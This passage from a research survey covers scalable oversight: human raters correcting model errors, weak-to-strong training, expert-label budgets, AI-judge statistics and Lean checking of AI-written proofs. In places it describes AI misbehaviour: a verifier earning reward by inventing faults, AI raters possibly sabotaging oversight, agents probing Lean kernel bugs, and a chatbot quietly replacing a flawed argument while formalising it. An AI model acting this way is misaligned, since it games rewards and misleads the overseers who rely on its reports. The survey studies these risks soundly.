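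Small errors in processing the data could have reversed some conclusions. The software that read answers to the cultural questions at first discarded 26% of the unassisted ratings, which people had typed in unexpected formats, but almost none of the ratings entered through Gemini's form. After Shi and colleagues fixed this, most of the apparent advantage of Gemini's assistance on that dataset disappeared.

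None of these studies recruited domain experts as raters. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that results could be very different with experts, particularly on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Experts might reject more bad advice because they can see what is wrong with it. They might also add less to what the model already knows, if both have learned from the same literature. Recruiting experts for even one condition of a study this size would be expensive, because 11,871 judgements at five minutes each would take nearly 1,000 hours.

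### Choosing between the two answers automatically

Combining unassisted committees with a model could have improved accuracy substantially, so Shi and colleagues tried to build an automatic router, a rule that decides for each item whether to use the committee's answer or the model's. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, statistical adjustment and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. The best pairing, Sonnet with unassisted committees, scored about one point above Sonnet's 67.0% on the test items. A perfect router would have scored 79.1%.

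A router has to identify items where the model is likely to be wrong and people are likely to be right. Confidence was a weak guide to both. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement among the three raters did worse, at 64%. Many useful corrections were also on items where the model gave the same wrong answer every time. On unsafe instructions to the household robot, a router that compared consistency missed 39 corrections because all five of Sonnet's attempts gave the same wrong verdict.

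The fact-checking model's confidence was much more informative, which is probably why the same approach worked there. Before hiring many raters, a developer could cheaply check whether people do better than the model on a sample of the items where it is least confident.

### How long people's different errors will remain useful

A second model could also catch the first one's mistakes, and at lower cost, but in Shi and colleagues' data it was less useful than a committee of human raters. Someone who always chose the correct answer when either Sonnet or Gemini had given it would have scored 74.9% on the test items, compared with 78.1% for Gemini and people and 79.1% for Sonnet and people. People were less accurate than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. The comparison slightly favours people, since each human answer combined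 the answers of three different raters, while each model answer combined five attempts by one model. It also covers only two models, and others might differ more from Sonnet than Gemini does.

Jain and colleagues give further reasons for keeping people involved. A system in training may find it harder to exploit two judges with different weaknesses than one. AI raters might also sabotage oversight, so it would be unwise to rely on them alone. On questions about what people want, the answers have to come from people. A model that predicted those answers accurately would reduce how often anyone had to ask, but someone would still have to keep checking its predictions against what people actually said, because their values could change.

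The main objection is that the opportunity shrinks as models improve, because it can't exceed the share of items the model gets wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time and people still correct 36.7% of its errors, even an ideal chooser gains only 1.8 percentage points. The same objection applies to the knowledge advantage that Recchia and colleagues found in earlier experiments.

Shi and colleagues' selection of tasks supports the objection. They reviewed more than forty benchmarks and accepted only those on which a model scored below 70% in screening. They most often rejected a benchmark because the model already scored too well. The 12.7% opportunity therefore comes from tasks chosen because models still fail at them. Also, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were no longer among the strongest models by October 2026. But developers will keep giving models harder work, and even a few errors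 can matter a great deal if they are dangerous. It is unclear whether ordinary raters could spot errors in that harder work. On the Humanity's Last Exam questions in Xu and colleagues' test, groups of raters were right only 12.5% of the time.

Measuring the opportunity also requires experts. Shi and colleagues required reference answers from experts or curated answer keys that were at least 90% accurate, so up to a tenth of the items could still have errors. Raters who make the same mistake as the answer key appear to have corrected the model. Jain and colleagues expect reliable reference answers to become harder to collect as models approach the experts' level.

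## How many expert labels it takes to train and to measure a model

Developers need expert labels to train models and to measure how good they are. Training can take surprisingly few labels, because a large model may already have learned most of what they contain. Measuring takes enough labels to keep chance error small, and an AI judge can replace only some of them. Researchers have estimated how many labels each purpose requires, but nearly all of the calculations assume that the expert is right.

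### What strong models learn from weak labels

Oversight would need few experts if a model could learn to give better answers than the people who label its training data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small models in the role of human evaluators. They fine-tuned a small model (gave it further training for one task) on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger "student" model on those labels, and another copy of it on correct labels for comparison. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

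PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. With a supervisor accuracy of 60%, a student accuracy of 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

Models trained on a weaker model's labels almost always outperformed the weaker model. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for confident answers that contradicted the weaker model's labels. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that the labels only have to indicate which of the stronger model's existing abilities to use, without teaching it anything new.

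The result was much worse for reward models, where the students recovered only about 10% of the gap. Students also copied their supervisors' mistakes, and a student that perfectly fitted an unlimited supply of weak labels would copy all of them. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end, but finding that point required correct labels. Burns and colleagues add that a future model may imitate people's mistakes more easily than a small model's, since it will have been trained on so much human writing.

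Later theory also suggests that more weak labels do not always help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses simple regression models and finds conditions under which a student beats its teacher only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. Under other conditions, more labels keep helping, provided the student is large enough. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its framework, training on weak labels alone does not lead to the correct answers, however many there are. In its experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to learn which weak labels to trust, because confident wrong labels do the most damage when new data differ from the old.

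In Anthropic's recent *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring against them as often as they liked, so the labels still guided the search. The models they trained were also small. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production tools, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

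#### Labelling only the easy cases

Experts could instead label the cases they find easy and rely on the model to apply what it learns to hard ones. Burns and colleagues called this easy-to-hard generalisation. Researchers disagree about how well it works. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy data gave almost the same results on hard tests as training on hard data, while other groups have found that the hardest examples improve results the most and easy ones very little.

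*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) suggests that the favourable results are partly due to tidy datasets. It tested easy-to-hard methods, and methods that use no labels, on data with three realistic defects: a feature other than truth stood out, the training set was unbalanced, or the task was impossible. Each defect could degrade performance significantly. In real use, such a failure could go unnoticed because nobody would have correct labels for the hard cases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the same point about research tasks that nobody can evaluate. Testing a method therefore requires some hard labels, even if it was trained without them.

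### Dividing a fixed budget between cheap and costly labels

The experiments so far used either weak labels or correct ones, but a developer can split a budget between the two. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that this is the usual situation, because people could judge most of an AI system's actions given enough time on each, but there are too many actions for that. The practical question is how much human time to spend per action. If larger models learn from fewer examples, the best plan may be to buy far fewer labels than developers do now and pay far more for each.

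Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured the trade-off on tasks with two possible answers. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, which came from a very small model, at $0.10. The dollar is only a unit here, since real expert labels cost far more. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, and tried different ways of dividing each budget. The best division changed as the budget grew:

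- Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. The budget could not cover enough labels of either kind to finish the training, so the larger number won.
- From $256 to $512, a mixture was best. The model had learned what it could from the weak labels, and the correct ones then repaired some of the errors.
- From $1,024, it was best to buy only correct labels, because there were enough of them to train the model fully.

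Averaged over three of the tasks, the best accuracy at each budget was as follows:

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

The 30% share of weak labels at $1,025 hardly contradicts the rule, because weak labels are so cheap. If the whole budget went on labels in that proportion, it bought about 420 weak labels and 980 correct ones, and the weak ones took 4% of the money. At $257, the same calculation gives about 1,220 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with the money split almost evenly.

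If a specialist earns $95 an hour and spends half an hour on each question, as in GPQA, each label costs about $48. If the same thresholds held, a developer with about $49,000 or more should buy only specialists' labels. They may well not hold, because they come from easy tasks and from weak labels produced by a small model, whose errors differ from those of ordinary raters. When Mallen and Belrose used a better model to produce the weak labels, weak labels alone did better and mixing mattered less.

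Better training technique sometimes improved accuracy about as much as a larger budget did. On a $65 budget, showing the model two labelled examples with each question raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, close to the accuracy reached without examples on four times the budget. The examples had weak labels, and their quality made little difference.

#### Larger models need fewer correct labels

Mallen and Belrose repeated the comparison on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with weak labels that were right 70% of the time. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out its full ability. For the 70-billion-parameter version, 256 were enough to bring out most of its ability. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so they found no budget at which weak labels would have helped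 it.

They call this weak evidence because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini to answer questions, and its fine-tuning service may include other improvements. But the result points in the same direction as earlier work and Shlegeris's conjecture. If it holds for current models, the supply of experts will limit training less than you would expect from their hourly rates, since a company that needs only a few dozen labels on a topic can afford to have several specialists spend a day on each label. The result applies only to knowledge the model already has. Teaching a model something new could still take many thousands of labels.

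### How many expert ratings a measurement needs

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's replies physicians would accept. If physicians rate 200 randomly chosen replies, the margin of error is about seven percentage points when the true share is near one half. An AI judge could rate thousands of replies cheaply, but its ratings may be biased. Kim keeps the expert ratings in the estimate and uses the AI ratings to make it more precise. She objects to the common practice of checking an AI judge against a few expert ratings, then discarding those ratings and relying on the judge from then on.

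An AI judge rates all N items, and experts rate a random n of them. The developer uses the AI rating of each item to predict the rating an expert would give. The estimate of the average expert rating is the average prediction over all N items, plus the average amount by which the experts' ratings exceeded the predictions on the n items they rated. If the judge is too generous, the second part is negative and removes the bias. The estimate is valid even when the predictions are poor, because the developer chose the experts' items at random.

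Its precision does depend on the predictions. Let σ² be the variance of the expert ratings, and R² the share of that variance that the AI ratings predict. The variance of the estimate is approximately

(σ²/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − R²)].

Let n* be the number of expert ratings that would give the desired precision without AI help. Their average has variance σ²/n*. Setting the two variances equal and multiplying by N/σ² gives

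N/n* = 1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − R²),

and solving for n gives

n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N).

As N grows, the denominator approaches 1 and n falls toward n*(1 − R²), a limit that more AI ratings cannot lower. With unlimited AI ratings, the developer would know the average prediction exactly, but would still need experts to measure the part of their ratings that the judge cannot predict, which varies from item to item.

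Kim's example has n* = 200 and R² = 0.7. The floor is 200 × 0.3 = 60 expert ratings, and 2,000 AI ratings bring the requirement to 60/0.93, or 65. The formula gives these requirements for other values, rounded up:

| R² | 400 AI ratings | 2,000 AI ratings | Unlimited AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few thousand AI ratings. After that, only a better judge helps.

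An R² of 0.7 is hard to reach. If half of all replies are acceptable and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, a judge that agrees with the expert a fraction a of the time has an R² of (2a − 1)², so even 90% agreement gives only 0.64. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human graders 66% of the time, which would give an R² of about 0.10 and require at least 180 expert ratings instead of 200.

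The developer also has to estimate R² in advance from a pilot study, and a small or unrepresentative pilot can make the judge look better than it is. If the developer plans for an R² of 0.7 and collects 65 expert ratings, but the true figure is 0.5, the result is only as precise as 126 expert ratings instead of the intended 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

### Why the saving stops at about half for the newest models

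The floor might seem to be a weakness of Kim's particular estimate, which a cleverer method could avoid. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, had already shown that it is not, at least for pass-or-fail verdicts on randomly chosen items. They proved that no unbiased method can make expert labels go further than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the AI judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Dividing n* by this factor gives n*(1 − ρ²), which is Kim's floor, since her R² is an estimate of ρ².

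Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. The judge then saves at most half of the expert labels, so a developer who would have needed 200 still needs at least 100. Kim's formula gives the number of experts for a given R², and the theorem rules out the higher values of R² when the model is at least as accurate as its judge.

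For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of the answers correctly. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so only half of its rejections are correct and ρ² is 0.44. At worst, it approves everything. It is still right 900 times, but its verdicts contain no information and save no expert labels.

A more accurate judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a larger factor. If it makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit on that factor rises from 2 to 2/ε. By this bound, a judge must make at most 60% as many mistakes as the model to reach Kim's R² of 0.7. That is plausible when a developer uses its strongest model to grade a small, cheap one, but less plausible when the strongest model is being measured.

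In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, pass-or-fail verdicts from a judge model saved more than half the expert labels only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and the saving was often well below half. Letting the judge give probabilities helped a little. The models tested are now old, but the theorem does not depend on which models are used. It does assume that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Where checking is much easier, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialised grader, a judge can be more accurate than the model being evaluated and the saving can exceed half. The theorem also applies to crowd workers, whose labels help little if their majority vote is less accurate than that model.

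Using an AI judge without any expert labels can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets those 80 plus 10 more. The judge marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong, so A loses 5 points for its extra correct answers and scores 95, while B loses 10 and scores 90, although B is the better model. Dorner and colleagues prove that the better model always scores lower on yes-or-no questions when every model correctly answers every question the judge does.

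#### Certifying that failures are rare

A regulator may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The test uses a small set of human labels to estimate how often an AI judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. It then adjusts the limit for both rates and for the uncertainty in estimating them, which keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe model below 5%.

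The table applies Feng and colleagues' formula to a judge that flags 90% of bad responses and 10% of good ones. It shows how low a model's true failure rate must be for the model to have a 50% chance of passing.

| Evidence | Limit of 25% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 18% | 5% |
| 100 human labels and 10,000 AI ratings | 19% | 4% |
| 10,000 AI ratings, with the judge's error rates known exactly | 24% | 9% |

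The 10,000 AI ratings barely help with the first limit and slightly worsen the second. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels, which are too few to determine the judge's error rates well. When failures are rare, false alarms are a large share of what the judge flags, so a small error in estimating the false-alarm rate matters a great deal. Feng and colleagues accept that methods closer to Kim's can detect more with the same data, but they prefer their own because developers can also use it to learn how the judge goes wrong.

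In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) correct reported accuracy in a similar way. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, a model that is right half the time appears to score 60%, while one that is right 90% of the time appears to score 84%. The better model's lead appears to be 24 points when it is actually 40. The correction still works if the test questions are harder than the ones the experts labelled, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. To save expert time, they start with about ten labels each for correct and incorrect answers, then collect more for whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

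### Which items experts should label

In Kim's examples, sending experts a larger share of the items on which the AI judge does worst only modestly reduces the number of expert ratings needed. One example has two groups of 500 items, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match 200 expert ratings, the plan with the fewest ratings has experts rate 94 items, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. A bad plan that concentrates on the first group needs 195. By the same formula, sampling both groups at an equal rate needs about 101, so the best plan saves 7% compared with equal sampling. In the most favourable case Kim reports, the saving is 12.9%.

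Choosing which examples to label also brought small gains in training. After a first round of training on weak labels, Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the examples where the model gave its two answers the closest probabilities. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257, but made no difference with larger budgets. The method also requires experts to wait until the first round is over.

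An AI judge can be uncertain about an item because it lacks information or because experts themselves disagree, and an expert label helps only in the first case. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two. If physicians split evenly over a reply and the judge already predicts an even split, another physician's label won't improve the prediction. Lail, who works for the evaluation company Composo AI, fitted a small statistical model that uses existing labels to estimate how far to trust the judge on each item.

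He tried it on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the second sentence followed from the first. Each rule could send a tenth of the pairs for more labels. Choosing the pairs on which the judge lacked information removed 83% more error than choosing those with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far did almost as well, and an organisation can do that without any statistics. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all of the pairs, so the more elaborate method had little room to do better in this test.

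Asking the judge how confident it was did not work. In another of Lail's experiments, the judge predicted the rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no useful information, and 15 when it contained nearly all the relevant information.

A developer who is building a labelled dataset, with no model to train or measure yet, needs a limit on how many of the labels are wrong. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) presents a method that combines cheap AI or crowd labels with expert ones and guarantees, with high probability, that the overall error is small. The paper tests the method on text, images and protein structure analysis.

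### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model with such partial judgements.

Each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask only whether the answer in that specialist's field is correct. A "yes" gives the question a full label, while a "no" only rules out that answer.

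Let A be the model's accuracy. When the model is right, it never chooses an answer that a specialist has correctly ruled out. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist has ruled out one of those same K − 1 at random, so the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1). The probability q that the model avoids the ruled-out answer is therefore

q = 1 − (1 − A)/(K − 1),

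which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and 80% accuracy, the model avoids the ruled-out answer 93.3% of the time. The researchers measure the 93.3% and calculate the 80% from it.

This estimate is noisier than one from full labels, because working back multiplies any chance error in q by K − 1. With n_c labels that rule something out, its variance is (K − 1)²q(1 − q)/n_c, which simplifies to (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n_c. With n_o full labels, the variance is A(1 − A)/n_o. The two are equal when

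n_c = (1 + (K − 2)/A) × n_o.

For four options and 80% accuracy, the ratio is 1 + 2/0.8 = 3.5, so it takes 700 of these labels to replace 200 full ones. With ten options and the same accuracy, the ratio is 11. The ratio is also higher for less accurate models, at 5 for four options and 50% accuracy.

The procedure needs fewer questions than the ratio suggests, because a specialist who says "yes" provides a full label. With four options, about a quarter of the questions reach the specialist whose option is correct. Asking 431 questions should therefore produce about 108 full labels and 323 that each rule out one option. Those 323 are equivalent to another 92 full labels, for a total of 200. If one expert could answer every question, the procedure would save money only if asking a specialist about one option cost less than about 46% of a full answer. Where no such expert exists, it may be the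 only way to get a measurement.

Yin and colleagues tried the method on medical and financial questions. They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, which improved the agents' performance. The method needs specialists whose rejections are reliable. If 2% of the answers they rule out are in fact correct, the estimate for the 80% model falls to 75.6%, because multiplying by K − 1 also magnifies the effect of their mistakes. Specialists would therefore have to be most careful on questions with many options.

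### When the experts are wrong

The other calculations also depend on accurate experts. Kim treats human ratings as the gold standard and acknowledges that her method does not handle unreliable raters. Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree, or that an accepted procedure has settled their disagreements. But the physicians who graded HealthBench disagreed on more than a fifth of cases, and GDPval's graders agreed at a rate that implies each was right only about 82% of the time.

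Suppose experts with that accuracy grade a model that is right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are random. They will approve 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 75.6% of its answers. Collecting more labels will bring the measured accuracy closer to 75.6% rather than the true 90%. A developer could correct for this the way Lee and colleagues correct an AI judge, but would first have to measure the experts' error rates, which requires more accurate labels than the experts supply.

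Random mistakes do less harm when the developer only wants to know which of two models is better. The same experts would score an 80% model at 69.2%, so the better model still scores higher. But the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.4 and each score is noisier, so detecting the gap takes nearly four times as many labels. Dorner and colleagues found that a judge who was right only 60% of the time, with random errors, ranked models in almost exactly the right order when there was enough data.

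Mistakes that the experts share are more serious, because they can favour one model over another. An AI judge that makes the same mistakes will predict the experts' ratings well, so its R² will be high. A developer using Kim's formula will then conclude that fewer expert ratings are enough.

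## Checking AI-written mathematics in 2026

Calculations about expert labels assume that someone knows the right answer. Mathematics comes closest to meeting that assumption, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. It therefore shows most clearly what experts still have to do when a machine does part of the checking. By late 2026, AI systems were producing proofs faster than mathematicians could read them.

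### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of "thinking" in ChatGPT's Pro mode, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

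OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

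Estimating an error rate from the three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts would require knowing how many of the manuscripts a competent reader had gone through closely, and one day is very little time for that. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some computer-checkable code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. That leaves roughly 400 that only a reader can check, whether a person or another model. If a specialist needed 20 hours for each, checking them would take 8,000 hours, compared with about 1,100 hours of Pro-mode computing for all 372 results.

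### What Lean certifies

OpenAI's code is in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians. He uses it mainly for its library, Mathlib, a large collection of mathematics that others have already formalised. Checking a theorem works like this:

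1. Someone writes the statement in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib or adding new ones.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof of that statement, also in Lean.
3. Lean compiles the code into a fully detailed proof, in which every step applies a rule of logic, an axiom or an earlier result.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Lean's kernel can check a proof without mathematical insight, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is. But "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, lists four questions to ask about AI-generated code. Does the Lean statement mean the same thing as the theorem in ordinary language? Does the code compile? Is the theorem it proves really the one claimed? And does the proof pass only because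 of a kernel bug?

#### The Riemann hypothesis

Those questions had their biggest test eight days after Buzzard's post. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points with real part ½. It matters because these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One person reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish.

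The machine checks logged in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) took hours. Sutherland ran them at MIT on the day of the announcement. All 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC. Lean's own kernel had rechecked every file by about 18:17, and an independently written kernel had accepted the whole proof by 19:06. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption.

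The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions in the result's favor. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several kernels accepted the proof.

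Mathematicians could certify the proof without any of them having read it. The expert judgement went into one short statement and the definitions behind it, and most of that work was finished before the proof existed.

A proof on paper is not checked this way. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

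#### Trusting the kernel

The kernel is the one piece of software that everything else depends on, and in 2026 AI agents became good at finding bugs in it. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, which its creator describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of its own consistency, meaning roughly that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. Another is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, because a compiler bug that affects one version is unlikely to affect the other.

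Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof and con-leche then helped check a proof by Claude. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also have had to pass all the other kernels, which different people wrote in different languages. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) also notes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly told to.

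Hardware can be a tighter limit than expertise. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What a Lean check leaves to people

#### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

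Buzzard gives a two-line attempt to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as an example. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The code compiles, but the statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this at once.

Other statements take much longer to read. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. A company called Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved, presumably because a garbled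 classification would probably be false and so impossible to prove. However, a proof does not rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier but leaves it true.

Code can also accompany a paper without proving its main result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" could easily assume so. By mid-November, five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically run Buzzard's tests on many of the manuscripts, though he had no reason to expect failures.

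#### Whether the written proof is right

A Lean check covers only the Lean proof, which may differ from the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The successful check therefore did not show that the original argument was correct.

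Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches between the written text and the Lean code of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the text bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest result in the code needs five and so proves less. They do not claim that the lemma is false, and they accept that the code establishes the final theorem. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

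How much this matters depends on what people want from the paper. Those who need only the theorem can rely on the code, but those who want to reuse the lemma or learn the method need a correct written argument, so someone still has to read it closely. AI can help with that too, as the chatbot that Bastounis and colleagues asked about the lemma found the discrepancy in under four minutes.

#### Whether the result is new

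Lean cannot check whether someone else proved a theorem first, or whether a paper credits the people whose ideas it uses. In August 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported that mathematicians had accused OpenAI of not adequately crediting earlier results. A spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness and met the standards expected of human mathematicians. The company also planned small updates to the paper. Settling such a dispute takes people who know the literature of a narrow field, even when the proof is correct.

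### Training a grader on expert marks

Most mathematics is still written in ordinary prose, so developers who want to train models on written proofs need a way to mark them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to do this. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier model attempt them. Mathematical experts then marked a random sample of the attempts, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Shao and colleagues don't report how many proofs the experts marked, so the result can't be compared with the label budgets that other researchers have measured.

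The grader, which they call a verifier, reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a mark. During training, its reward was

1 − |its mark − the expert's mark|,

so a verifier that gave 0.5 where the expert had given 0 earned half the reward. This formula has a loophole. If a proof deserves a 0, the verifier can earn full reward by giving it a 0 and inventing the reason.

To close the loophole, the experts also rated a set of the verifier's critiques on whether the faults were real and justified the mark. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned from these ratings to rate critiques itself. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct mark with an invented fault earned little or nothing. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the marks. But both averages came from the meta-verifier,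 and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the gain may not be real.

The verifier then served as the reward model for a third model, which wrote proofs and assessed its own work. The proof's mark counted for 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment for 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof and rated it worthless could therefore earn 0.24, while one that rated the same proof perfect earned nothing.

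#### When automatic labels replaced the experts

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find and marking them took experts longer. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several of the verifier's critiques to work from. They noticed that judging a critique is easier than finding a fault from scratch, and that more critiques of the same proof catch more of its faults. So they automated the procedure:

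1. The verifier produces many independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives several opinions, and the critique stands if a majority support it.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest mark stand, the proof gets that mark.
4. If no critique with a fault stands, the proof gets a 1.
5. Unclear cases go to a human expert or are thrown away.

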